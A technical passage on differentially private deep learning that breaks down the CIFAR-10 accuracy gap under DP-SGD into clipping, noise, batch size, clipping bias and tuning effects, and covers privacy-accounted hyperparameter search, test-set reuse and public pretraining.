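At ε = 8, the WRN-16-4's accuracy gap is 14.5 points. Accuracy falls 5.1 points from the ordinary recipe (about 94%) to the private recipe with clipping but no noise (88.9%), then another 9.4 points when noise is added (79.5%). At ε = 1, accuracy is 56.8%, so the second drop grows to 32.1 points and the whole gap to 37.2. By this split, noise causes about two-thirds of the gap at ε = 8 and six-sevenths of it at ε = 1.

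The 94% figure may be slightly low. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reports 95.2% for a network of the same depth and twice the width. An ordinary WRN-16-4 probably scores between 94% and 95.2%, so the first drop could be about a percentage point larger.

### Switching on one change at a time

The first drop includes the effects of more than clipping, because the private recipe differs from the ordinary one in many other ways. It uses different normalisation layers, a simpler optimiser and much larger batches, so it makes far fewer updates in the same number of passes through the data. At the ordinary batch size of 128, 200 passes take about 78,000 updates, while the private run at ε = 8 makes about as many passes in 2,468.

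One can separate these causes by starting from the ordinary recipe and making one change per run. The dashes in the table mark the extra runs needed for the WRN-16-4. The table assumes that the 88.9% run differed from the ε = 8 settings only in the noise.

| Change from the run above | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary recipe | about 94% |
| Group normalisation and weight standardisation instead of batch normalisation | – |
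| No momentum or weight decay, constant learning rate | – |
| Batches of 4,096, 2,468 updates, 16 augmentations per image, parameter averaging | – |
| Clipping to length 1 | 88.9% |
| Noise with σ = 3.0 | 79.5% |
| Noise with σ = 10.0, and only 875 updates | 56.8% |

Some of these changes may raise accuracy, so the loss from clipping alone could be larger or smaller than 5.1 points. The last row also combines two changes, because training has to stop early under the stricter budget. A noise-free run of 875 updates would show how much of the 32.1 points comes from the shorter training.

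Each row needs its own learning rate, for the reason given in the section on references, and several runs with different random seeds. De and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs at ε = 8. With one run per row, the difference between two rows would be uncertain by about one point, which is as large as some of the effects. Averaging five runs per row reduces that uncertainty to about 0.4 points.

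The order in which the changes are made also matters, because clipping and noise interact. The private recipe scored 88.9% with clipping alone and 79.5% with both clipping and noise. Suppose it scored 92% with neither and 90% with noise alone (these two figures are invented). Clipping would then lower accuracy by 3.1 points if it were added first and by 10.5 points if it were added after noise. Neither figure is more correct, so it is best to run all four combinations and report all the results.

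Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested clipping and noise separately on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in *Inference and Interference*. Ordinary training tolerated as much noise as an ε = 1 guarantee requires, but clipping to the level of the ε = 1 model reduced test accuracy considerably. They conclude that clipping appears to do more harm than noise.

The two comparisons add the changes in different orders, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the split for the WRN-16-4. Watson and colleagues observed that most individual gradients were longer than the clipping norm, so the noise in their noise-only run was smaller relative to the gradient than it would be in a private run. Part of the harm they attribute to clipping probably occurs because clipping shortens the gradient enough for the noise to matter.

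### How long the noise is

For a network with n weights, the noise in the summed gradient is about σC√n long, as the previous section explained, so in the averaged gradient its length is about σC√n/B. The layer table in Zagoruyko and Komodakis gives about 2.75 million weights for the WRN-16-4. With σ = 9.3, C = 1 and B = 4,096, the length is

9.3 × √2,750,000 / 4,096 ≈ 3.8.

The average of the 4,096 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, which it reaches only if they all point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, its length would be about 0.016.

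The σ of 9.3 comes from Tang and colleagues, who used a tighter accountant at ε = 1. The run that scored 56.8% used σ = 10.0 for the same 875 updates, so its noise was slightly larger. The table gives the noise for four of De and colleagues' runs, all with C = 1.

| Network | ε | σ | Batch size | Length of the noise | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-16-4 | 1 | 10.0 | 4,096 | 4.0 | 56.8% |
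| WRN-40-4 | 1 | 40.0 | 16,384 | 7.3 | 56.4% |
| WRN-16-4 | 8 | 3.0 | 4,096 | 1.2 | 79.5% |
| WRN-40-4 | 8 | 9.4 | 16,384 | 1.7 | 81.4% |

In every run, the noise vector is longer than the gradient's maximum possible length. Within each network, longer noise is associated with lower accuracy, but noise length predicts accuracy poorly across networks. At ε = 1, the WRN-40-4's noise is almost twice as long as the WRN-16-4's, yet their accuracy is nearly the same. At ε = 8, the WRN-40-4 has longer noise and higher accuracy.

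### Why training still works

Very little of the noise lies along the gradient. The noise has a standard deviation of σC/B in that direction, which is 0.0023 for σ = 9.3. A gradient of length 0.2 is almost 90 times as large.

Any part of the gradient that keeps a consistent direction also accumulates faster than the noise. If a part with length 0.2 kept the same direction for all 875 updates, it would move the weights by 175η, where η is the learning rate. The noise has a new random direction at each update, so its total length grows only with the square root of the number of updates, to about 111η. Real gradients change direction during training, so only their consistent part accumulates this way.

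The remaining noise can still do harm by pushing the weights in directions that raise the loss. If g is the average gradient, H the matrix of curvatures of the loss, and clipping is ignored, the expected change in the loss from one update is approximately

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2) · [gᵀHg + (σC/B)² · tr(H)].

The first term is the progress and the last is the damage from noise. The damage depends on tr(H), the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and not separately on the number of weights. Adding a million weights that hardly affect the loss makes the noise vector longer but adds almost nothing to tr(H). Private training favours low learning rates because halving η halves the progress but cuts the damage to a quarter.

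The old belief that large networks must fail under DP-SGD therefore mistook the noise's length for the damage it does.

De and colleagues' first experiments at ε = 8 gave the belief some support, because networks deeper than the WRN-16-4 did worse. To find out why, they trained networks of 16 to 100 layers at σ = 2 until the privacy budget reached ε = 64, which is far too weak a guarantee to be useful. The deeper networks learned more slowly at first, but some later overtook the shallow one. When each image's gradient was averaged over 16 augmented copies, the WRN-40-4 was already clearly ahead at ε = 8. So the best depth depends on the privacy budget and the training recipe, and a small network can still be the right choice at ε = 1.

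Gradient measurements suggest that the useful part of the gradient lies in a few directions. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) computed the effective rank of one convolutional layer's gradient, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of it. Adding noise for ε = 4 raised it from 6 to 483. In simulations with the WRN-16-4's measured gradients, the strongest direction still stayed close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 at a batch size of 256 and at least 0.99 at 1,024 and above.

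Their accuracies need more caution. Their best CIFAR-10 result is 50.3% at ε = 4, against 71.9% for De and colleagues' WRN-16-4. Their table also gives gradient lengths of up to 1.76, but its noise figures imply a clipping norm of 1, and an average of clipped gradients can't be longer than the clipping norm. They may have measured the gradients before clipping, so the table's signal-to-noise ratios are probably too high.

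Extra weights can still do some harm. Watson and colleagues moved the weights of an ordinarily trained model in 100 random directions, and the loss rose rapidly in every one. They also found that removing most of a network's smallest weights before private training could improve its test accuracy. Random noise evidently does some damage, which can be worse in a larger network, although the damage doesn't grow in proportion to the noise's length.

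### What a larger batch changes

Larger batches shorten the noise. Shanmugam and colleagues report that for the WRN-16-4 at ε = 4, the noise's length falls from 5.71 with batches of 256 to 2.23 with 1,024 and 1.01 with 4,096.

A fair comparison must account for the number of updates, since sixteen batches of 256 contain as many images as one batch of 4,096. Sixteen small updates at learning rate η add noise with a total length of 5.71η × √16, or about 23η. One large update at rate 16η adds 1.01 × 16η, or about 16η. The larger batch therefore reduces the noise by about 30% for the same progress, rather than the 82% found by comparing 5.71 with 1.01 directly.

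Even this advantage disappears when σ is large, because σ then has to grow with the square root of the batch size for a fixed number of passes through the data, which makes the two totals equal. Tramèr and Boneh tested this at ε = 3 with batches of 512 to 4,096, raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and found almost identical training curves.

De and colleagues gained about 8 points of validation accuracy on the WRN-16-4 by increasing the batch size from 256 to 16,384, because they retuned the number of updates for each size. The best number of passes through the training data was roughly constant for small batches, but for large batches the best number of updates was constant, so the number of passes rose with the batch size. Much of the benefit of very large batches therefore comes from processing more images within the same privacy budget. They suggest batches of about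 2,048 for people with limited computing power.

*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky et al., 2026) compared several optimisers and found that the best batch size was 10 to 100 times as large for private training as for non-private training.

### Clipping bias

Noise averages out over many updates, but clipping can push every update in the same wrong direction. This systematic error is called clipping bias. For example, if a model has one weight and three training images with gradients of 3, −1 and −1, the average gradient is 1/3. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the first gradient to 1, so the average becomes −1/3 and the update goes the wrong way. More data with the same mix of gradients wouldn't correct this.

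Raising C to 3 would remove the bias, because no gradient would need shortening. But it would also triple the noise, which has a standard deviation of σC, without tripling the gradient. Lowering C reduces the noise relative to the gradient but adds bias, until every gradient is longer than C. Beyond that point, lowering C shrinks the gradient and the noise by the same factor, and a higher learning rate compensates exactly. De and colleagues found similar accuracy over a wide range of small clipping norms, which they take as a sign that reducing noise may matter more than reducing bias.

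The bias depends on how much the individual gradients differ. Watson and colleagues measure this with the ratio

R = (average squared distance of the gradients from their mean) / (squared length of the mean).

If every gradient is at least C long, the average clipped gradient has a component of at least C(1 − R/2) in the true direction. This guarantees some progress when R is below 2. In the example with one weight, R is 32, so the formula doesn't guarantee any progress.

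Gaponov and colleagues prove a related result that also covers gradients shorter than C. Clipping multiplies the true average gradient by a positive number and adds an error. Relative to that multiplier, the error is at most a constant times the smaller of s and s²/C, where s is the spread of the individual gradients. When the gradients are similar, clipping mostly amounts to a lower learning rate, which is easy to correct. When they differ widely, the error may prevent training from improving past a certain point.

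R probably rises late in training, when the average gradient approaches zero but the gradients of individual images still point in different directions, so clipping would do the most harm then. This may also help explain why averaging the gradients of 16 augmented copies of each image before clipping works so well, since averaging removes some of the differences between gradients that clipping would turn into bias.

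Reducing either noise or clipping bias can make the other worse. Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering*, tested an existing method for each on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer network. A filter that reduces noise by averaging over past updates did worse than plain DP-SGD in one setting, which they attribute to extra bias from the old gradients. A method that reduces clipping bias by averaging each image's recent gradients before clipping was ineffective at ε = 1, where noise dominated. Anyone planning to reduce one of the two should therefore measure how much each contributes to the accuracy gap at the ε they intend to use.

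### A warm start and the role of early training

One explanation for the loss is that noise harms training at the beginning, before the network has learned any useful features. Tang and colleagues provide evidence on this by comparing a random start with a "warm" start from the synthetic features described earlier. The warm start added 2.7 points of accuracy without noise and 12.5 points with σ = 9.3, the noise level for ε = 1.

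They also tracked accuracy during training, at a learning rate of 0.4. The private runs from both starts improved at about the same rate and fell behind their noise-free counterparts at similar rates. So the warm start gave the network a lead that lasted until the end of training, but didn't make it more resistant to noise.

This only partly supports the early-training explanation. With a warm start and the whole network trained throughout, accuracy is 69.0% at ε = 1 and 91.7% without noise. The 22.7-point gap remains even though the network no longer has to learn its basic features under noise.

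Watson and colleagues found that late training matters more. They trained a ResNet-18 for 30 passes at ε ≈ 7, using either ordinary or private updates for the first three passes and either kind for the rest. The later updates determined the result. A model that started with ordinary training and switched to DP-SGD lost its lead, and its loss rose to about the level of a model that had used DP-SGD throughout. (The mixed runs have no privacy guarantee, since the ordinary updates are unprotected.)

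The difference in ε may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. At a constant learning rate, noise and clipping bias stop the loss from falling below some level. A run at ε ≈ 7 probably has enough updates to reach that level from any starting point, while a short run at ε = 1 probably doesn't, so its result depends more on where it started. The warm start helps less at ε = 8 (5.0 points), which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly by repeating the switching experiment at ε = 1.

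### Whether some of the loss is unavoidable

A better recipe might recover any of the losses described so far. Two theoretical arguments suggest that some loss must remain.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves a lower bound on the noise. It considers one shuffled pass through the data, divided into M updates, and an attacker who sees every noisy update. It measures leakage by κ, the greatest distance between the attacker's curve of misses against false alarms and the line for random guessing. At least one of these must hold:

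σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With batches of 4,096, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 12 updates. The first condition then requires σ ≥ 0.45, which De and colleagues' WRN-16-4 runs met with values from 3.0 to 10.0. If σ were below 0.45, κ would have to be at least 0.29, so an attacker could keep both misses and false alarms below about 30%. The paper's conversion turns this into ε ≥ 0.87. The bound therefore doesn't rule out ε = 1 even with σ below 0.45, and it explains none of the measured gap.

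The paper reports that noise at its threshold already lowers accuracy substantially in its experiments. But σ alone doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost, because the program divides the noise by the batch size. For a WRN-16-4 with batches of 4,096, σ = 0.45 gives a noise vector with a length of only 0.18. The paper attributes the limit to the worst-case attacker in the standard definition rather than to DP-SGD itself. A real attacker who sees only the finished model might learn less, but proving a guarantee for that case is much harder.

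The other argument concerns rare examples. In "Does Learning Require Memorization?" (2020), Vitaly Feldman models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, some so rare that only one member appears in the training set. Nothing in the training set shows whether such an image is a useless oddity or the only example of a kind that will appear again in the test set. A model that doesn't fit the image's label will probably also misclassify similar test images. Each such failure lowers accuracy by only about 1/n, where n is the number of training images, but a long-tailed dataset contains many of these images. If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were one of a kind, failing to learn from any of them could lower test accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

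Differential privacy restricts exactly this kind of learning. The Gaussian approximation from the section on comparing guarantees summarises a run by μ, which is about 0.24 for the WRN-16-4 at ε = 1 and 1.4 at ε = 8. Suppose a network would label a certain image correctly 10% of the time without having trained on it. Training on it can then raise this to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + μ),

which is about 15% at ε = 1 and 55% at ε = 8. Ordinary training can raise it to nearly 100%.

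A small group of images can influence training more than a single image can. If k images all pull the weights in the same direction, they can shift the run by at most about kμ standard deviations. A kind of image therefore needs at least 13 training examples to shift the run by three standard deviations at ε = 1, and at least three at ε = 8.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for a model that learns only from the private images, but its size on CIFAR-10 is unknown. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) estimated which training images ordinary networks memorise, and found that removing those images lowered test accuracy. Their experiments used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have far more classes and fewer images per class. On CIFAR-10, De and colleagues' network pretrained on ImageNet reaches about 95% accuracy at ε = 1, so with pretrained features, at most about 5% of the test images can depend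 on memorising private examples. A network trained from scratch may depend on them more, because it can learn about unusual kinds of image only from those examples.

### Classes and images that lose most

We should expect the loss to be uneven, by the same reasoning. "Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented classes and groups than for the rest. In one experiment, a gender classifier trained without privacy was less accurate on darker-skinned faces, and private training widened the difference.

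They attribute this to both the clipping and the noise in DP-SGD. A network is slow to fit unusual examples, so their gradients stay large and clipping shortens them most. The noise is the same for every group, so it obscures a small group's gradients more easily than a large group's. Esipova and colleagues (2023) later identified the change in gradient direction caused by unequal clipping as the most important source of the disparity. If that holds generally, reducing the noise alone won't make the accuracy loss even across groups.

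CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, so no class is underrepresented. But some classes are harder than others, and each contains both common and unusual images. Frogs photographed from an odd angle may be as rare in the training set as members of a minority group are in a dataset of people. Most CIFAR-10 papers report overall accuracy, which doesn't show how accuracy differs between classes or between common and unusual images.

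One can compute the gap separately for each class using the existing private and reference models, without further training. Each class has only 1,000 test images, so at accuracies of about 80% and 94%, sampling error alone gives a class's gap a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Differences of two or three points between classes may therefore be due to chance. For individual images, it is more informative to count how many of, say, five private and five reference models classify each one correctly. The images to examine first are those that every reference model gets right and every private model gets wrong.

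## Tuning both models and keeping the test set clean

A more thorough search for good settings can narrow the gap by several points without any new method. In *TAN Without a Burn*, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) privately trained the same ImageNet network as De and colleagues, from scratch at ε = 8. They got 30.2% accuracy with the earlier recipe and 39.2% after searching over learning rates, weight averaging, augmentations, batch sizes and numbers of steps.

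Tuning the non-private model poorly also narrows the gap, but misleadingly, because it lowers that model's accuracy. Tuning either model requires data for comparing hyperparameter settings. Choosing settings based on the private images leaks information about those images, and choosing them based on the test images inflates the reported accuracy.

### How a search leaks

Suppose a developer trains twenty private models with different learning rates, each at ε = 8, and publishes the best one. The privacy accountant's figure of 8 covers only one training run, not the choice among the twenty, which also depended on the private images.

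Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, built a small example of such a leak. They trained a simple linear classifier on 40 points, with one setting that controls how heavily training penalises misclassified points. When they added eight outliers, the best value was about 8. Without the outliers, raising the setting only reduced accuracy. Anyone who saw the chosen value could therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data. They designed the example to leak and trained without privacy, so it shows that a leak is possible but gives little evidence of how large such leaks usually are.

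De and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not count the privacy lost through tuning, because they preferred thorough sweeps that would show how the settings affect accuracy. Sander and colleagues don't count it either, and describe the common assumption that a few settings carry too little information to matter. Differential privacy limits the worst-case privacy loss, and a single image can decide which setting is chosen when two score almost equally, so the assumption is plausible for a typical image but not for every image.

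Leaving the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning out of ε does little harm to comparisons between methods on CIFAR-10 if all of them are tuned with about the same effort. But a hospital that tuned on its own scans and reported only the ε of the final run would overstate its privacy guarantee.

Tuning can also weaken privacy in a way that even a full account of the search would not capture. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that the usual ways to raise accuracy at a fixed ε (larger batches, higher learning rates, more steps) also worsen measured privacy.

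### A random number of trials

The obvious fix is to count every trial against the privacy budget, but that uses up the budget quickly. Papernot and Steinke show that when the number of trials is fixed in advance, the worst-case privacy loss can grow in proportion to that number.

The remedy is to draw the number of trials, K, at random from a chosen distribution. In each trial, the program picks settings at random from a list fixed in advance and trains a private model with them. It releases only the best model and its settings. An attacker who sees an unusually good model can't tell whether a particular image helped or the search ran more trials.

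If each trial satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the released model has a guarantee of at most 2ε when K follows a logarithmic distribution, however many trials the program runs on average. DP-SGD needs a δ, so its cost does depend on the average, but only weakly. As before, one can treat a whole run as a single Gaussian measurement with parameter μ. Write ρ = μ²/2 and L = ln(1/δ). One run then has

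ε = ρ + 2√(ρL),

and the best of a random number of runs, averaging m, has

ε = 2√ρ · (√G + √(ln m + L)), where G solves (e^G − 1)/G = m.

For δ = 10^-5, L is 11.5, and a single run at ε = 8 has ρ = 1.05. For a search that averages ten trials, G is 3.6, so the total ε is 2 × 1.02 × (1.90 + 3.72), or about 11.5. The table gives the totals for this search and two longer ones.

| Average number of trials | Total ε, each trial at ε = 8 | Total ε for exactly that many trials, by composition | ε per trial for a total of 8 |
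| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11.5 | 32.5 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 69.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 174 | 4.5 |

Direct measurements of CIFAR-10 accuracy when the privacy budget includes the hyperparameter search are hard to find, but the last column allows an estimate. The WRN-40-4 scored 73.5% at ε = 4 and 78.8% at ε = 6, so it should score about 77% at ε = 5.3. Including ten trials in the budget would therefore lower the 81.4% result by about 4.5 points, and including a hundred would lower it by about 6.5. DP-RandP's accuracy depends less on ε and would fall by about two points with ten trials.

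These estimates optimistically assume that the search still finds equally good settings. Under the logarithmic distribution with an average of ten, there is a 27% chance that the program tries only one random setting. On average, the best setting tried beats about 75% of the settings on the list, compared with 91% for exactly ten trials. Papernot and Steinke ran into this problem in their own experiments. The Poisson distribution, which stays closer to its average, gave them the best results when they tuned the learning rate of a small network on MNIST.

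The proof also doesn't cover how people usually tune, which is to look at early results and try similar settings. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) offers a private method for this kind of search. It makes a noisy estimate of which direction improves the validation score and moves the settings that way.

In *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) start from a required accuracy and look for the privacy budget needed to reach it. Their method uses at most twice the original budget, which also covers choosing the settings, including ε itself. But the resulting ε depends on how the search went, so it isn't directly comparable with an ε fixed in advance.

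Papernot and Steinke suggest stating the privacy guarantee both with and without the search when including the search makes ε too large. For the worked example, that would be "ε = 8 for the final run, 11.5 including the search".

### Cheaper searches

Sander and colleagues reduced the computation needed for a hyperparameter search by shrinking the batch size and the noise together. The noise in the average gradient depends on σ/B, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, so a run with σ = 3 and batches of 4,096 has the same noise per update as one with σ = 0.375 and batches of 512. With the same number of steps, the smaller run needs an eighth of the computation. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy was almost the same. On ImageNet, they searched with batches of 128 instead of 16,384, which reduced a search from four days on 32 A100 GPUs to less than a day on one. The best settings were the same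 at every small batch size they tried.

They also used small batches to test the order of layers in a WRN-16-4. Placing group normalisation after the activation function, instead of before it as usual, raised accuracy considerably and made augmentation worthwhile. (The survey in Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, gives this result the wrong way round.)

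This saves computation, but the trial runs are close to non-private because ε is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee when σ is below 0.5. Sander and colleagues say their method can't be used when non-private training on the data isn't allowed, and they suggest tuning on a similar public dataset if one exists.

Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, save both by searching on a narrower network. A narrow network receives a shorter noise vector, so they raise its noise multiplier until the ratio of noise to gradient matches that of the wide one. In their CIFAR-10 example, the wide network uses σ ≈ 1 and the narrow one σ ≈ 6.9. By the Gaussian approximation, ten trials at that noise level would use a total ε of only about 0.5, on top of the 2 for the final run. The method transfers only learning rates, and they tested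 it on fully connected networks and transformers. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 2 is 41.8%, far below the WRN-40-4's 65.9%, so its value for strong image classifiers is unknown.

Another option is to give up some training images. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) treated 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images as public and used them to choose among 72 combinations of settings. The search then adds nothing to ε, as long as nobody claims that the privacy guarantee covers those images. The paper scored each combination on only 1,000 images, though, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

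Counting the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning also changes which methods look best. *DP-LAC* (2026) presents a language-model fine-tuning method that sets its own clipping norm. The method ranks first or second among those compared once the privacy loss from tuning is included. Hudişteanu and colleagues ran DP-MicroAdam with default settings, while De and colleagues tuned the learning rate and noise multiplier of their Wide-ResNets separately for every ε. Counting tuning should therefore improve DP-MicroAdam's standing relative to the Wide-ResNets.

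### What equal effort could mean

Copying settings from one model to the other lowers the accuracy of the model they weren't tuned for. Tramèr and Boneh's experiment showed that a learning rate suited to noisy training makes a noise-free reference less accurate, which shrinks the gap. Using non-private settings for private training widens it. De and colleagues warn that non-private defaults can be far from optimal under DP-SGD, and Bao and Bindschaedler draw the same conclusion from their survey of the literature.

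Even two private networks may need different settings. When Wang, Bu and Zhang widened a conventionally scaled network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, its best learning rate fell to less than a fifth of its original value.

Everybody agrees that both sides deserve equal tuning, but there are at least three ways to measure it.

**Equal trials** would give each side the same number of random settings, say 50. This is simple, but it favours the non-private reference because the usual Wide-ResNet recipe already includes the results of other people's searches. A private recipe also adds a clipping norm, a noise multiplier and a number of augmentations per image, all of which interact, so 50 trials cover much less of its search space.

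Giving both models **equal compute** favours the reference even more. Bao and Bindschaedler report that one pass of DP-SGD takes 10 to 30 times as long as an ordinary pass. The 81.4% run also computed as many image gradients as 21,000 ordinary passes, while an ordinary Wide-ResNet trains for 200. By gradient count alone, one private run uses as much compute as about 100 reference runs.

**Each side at its best** means tuning each model until further trials stop improving its validation accuracy. This is the right standard for measuring the gap because it removes the effect of careless tuning on either side. One model can need many more trials than the other. If the privacy budget has to cover the search, the private model's search must stop earlier, and the resulting loss in accuracy belongs in the gap because privacy causes it.

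Using the same number of tuning trials for each model makes more sense when comparing two private methods, since a team choosing between them will have limited time to tune either. Either way, the paper should report the number of trials, the range of each setting and the images used to choose among the trials, for both the private model and the reference.

### Choosing settings without the test images

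De and colleagues kept the test set out of their search by training on 45,000 images and validating on the other 5,000. Once they had chosen the settings, they retrained on all 50,000. Many groups still use this split. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026), for example, used it with an automated search.

At about 80% accuracy, a score on 5,000 images has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the setting with the highest validation accuracy may be ahead partly by chance. That inflates its validation accuracy but not its test accuracy, because the test images weren't used to choose the setting.

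Retraining on all the images recovers a little accuracy. Sander and colleagues trained a WRN-16-4 on subsets of CIFAR-10 with the same noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps. Accuracy was 72.9% with 40,000 images and 74.0% with 50,000, so the 5,000 validation images are probably worth about half a point. They also lower ε slightly, because each image enters a smaller share of the batches. (The ε of 7.3 printed for 40,000 images looks like a mistake, since the paper's own formula gives about 9.)

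Retraining complicates the privacy accounting, however, because the validation images influence first the settings and then the weights. A complete ε would have to cover both uses.

Gu and colleagues say that many papers on private training tune on the test set, which they call bad practice. They could reproduce the published accuracies of DP-BandMF, an earlier method with correlated noise, only by tuning on the test set too. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with and without tuning on the test set, at ε = 8 for the private methods. NoiseCurve is their own method. The models tuned on the test set were also trained on the full 50,000 training images.

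| Method | Tuned on validation images | Tuned on test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DP-SGD | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| DP-BandMF | 64.5% | 67.2% |
| NoiseCurve | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| Non-private | 84.1% | 82.7% |

The private methods gained between 1.1 and 2.7 points, of which the extra training images may explain about half a point. DP-BandMF's lead over DP-SGD grew from 0.5 to 2.1 points. This may be because DP-BandMF has an additional setting to tune (the number of steps over which the noise is correlated), which gives it more chances to fit the test set.

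The non-private accuracy fell by 1.4 points, although more training images and test-set tuning should both have raised it. The non-private model may have been tuned less than the private models, or the two accuracy figures may come from too few runs. This drop accounts for more than half of the decrease in DP-SGD's gap, from 20.1 points to 17.6.

Luck can account for part of such gains. If 72 settings were equally good and their errors on the test images were independent, the best would score about 0.9 points above the average. Real models tend to fail on the same images, which reduces this difference, while variation between training runs increases it. Tuning on the test set continues. Wang, Bu and Zhang used test accuracy to choose the learning rates for their final results, though they did so for both methods they compared.

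### Years of reuse

Even researchers who never tune on the test set choose architectures and recipes that became popular because they scored well on it. To examine this effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new images from the same source as CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing non-private classifiers on them (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for most models.

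The models with the highest original accuracy lost the least on the new images, and the ranking barely changed. If reuse of the test set had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the most test results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

If reusing the test set inflated only the reference model's accuracy, the gap would look too large, but this evidence suggests that the effect is small. Weaker models also lost more accuracy on the new images than stronger ones did. If private models follow the same pattern, their gap to the reference would be wider on new images than on the official test set.

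### Near-duplicate images

Barz and Denzler's *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images, about 330, are near-duplicates of training images. A model that has memorised the training copy can label the test copy correctly without having learned anything general. Non-private models memorise far more than private ones, so near-duplicates should favour the non-private reference model and make the gap look too large.

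The effect is probably small. If the reference would have labelled 95% of those images correctly anyway, memorising all of them adds only about 0.2 points to its accuracy. It could be larger if the duplicated images are unusually hard, but never more than 3.3 points. A random validation split has the same weakness, since near-duplicates can fall on both sides of it. (Overlap between CIFAR-10 and the images used for pretraining is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

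Near-duplicates within the training set weaken the privacy guarantee, because removing one copy of a photograph leaves most of its information in the other. A guarantee that covers both copies must allow for twice the shift in the clipped sum, as it must when an image is replaced, so the 81.4% run's ε again rises from 7.4 to about 17.5. Removing near-duplicates before training, or treating each group of them as a single record when clipping, avoids this.

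## Measuring the gap when public data is used

Pre-training on public images nearly closes the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, De and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy when training from scratch and 94.7% with a network pre-trained on ImageNet. This reduced the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images from 4,320 to 530. The pre-trained network's privacy guarantee covers the CIFAR-10 images but not the ImageNet images.

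Public data makes the gap harder to measure because the accuracy then comes from two datasets. The non-private reference needs the same public data, and some of the accuracy may come from the public data alone.

### Ordinary pre-training, then private fine-tuning

De and colleagues shrank ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs to 32×32 pixels and trained a WRN-28-10 on them for 240,000 steps, without clipping or noise. They then fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. The privacy accountant counts only the fine-tuning, because the pre-training uses no private images. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey, notes that the public images can differ from the private ones and may not even need labels.

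Fine-tuning needs fewer noisy steps because the network can already detect edges, textures and object parts, and mostly has to learn which combinations of them belong to each of the ten classes. A shorter run also needs less noise per step for the same ε. With batches of 4,096 at ε = 1, a run of 875 steps requires σ = 10, while a run of 100 steps requires only about σ = 3.4, by the Gaussian approximation from the section on comparing guarantees.

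Sometimes a longer run is better, though. When De and colleagues fine-tuned one network on ImageNet at ε = 8, after pre-training on a larger dataset, they used 4,000 steps with σ = 9.1. That was about 800 passes through the data, far more than is usual for non-private fine-tuning.

DP-SGD can update every weight or only the last layer, which in a WRN-28-10 has 6,410 of the network's roughly 36.5 million weights. On CIFAR-10, updating every weight gave higher accuracy at each ε, by 1.7 points at ε = 1 and 2.4 points at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, updating only the last layer gave higher accuracy, at 70.3% compared with 67.4%.

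Fine-tuning a subset of weights chosen from throughout the network can give higher accuracy than updating every weight or only the last layer. *An Optimization Framework for Differentially Private Sparse Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces SPARTA, a method for choosing that subset, and tests it on DeiT, a family of vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet. In one CIFAR-100 comparison with the smallest model, DeiT-Tiny, SPARTA reached 69.6% accuracy, against 61.2% for updating every weight and 58.1% for updating only the last layer.

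### Accuracies and the public data behind them

Tang and colleagues collected several results that use public data. Nasr and colleagues treated 2,000 of CIFAR-10's training images (4%) as public. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned large vision transformers (ViTs), one of them pre-trained on JFT, Google's unreleased collection of labelled web images. Panda and colleagues used BEiTv2, another transformer. De and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Bu and colleagues, who used a large ViT. The table also includes the best DeiT result from Hudişteanu and colleagues. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

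| Method | Public data | Network | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasr and colleagues | 2,000 CIFAR-10 images | WRN-16-4 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 77.9 | – |
| De and colleagues, last layer | ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
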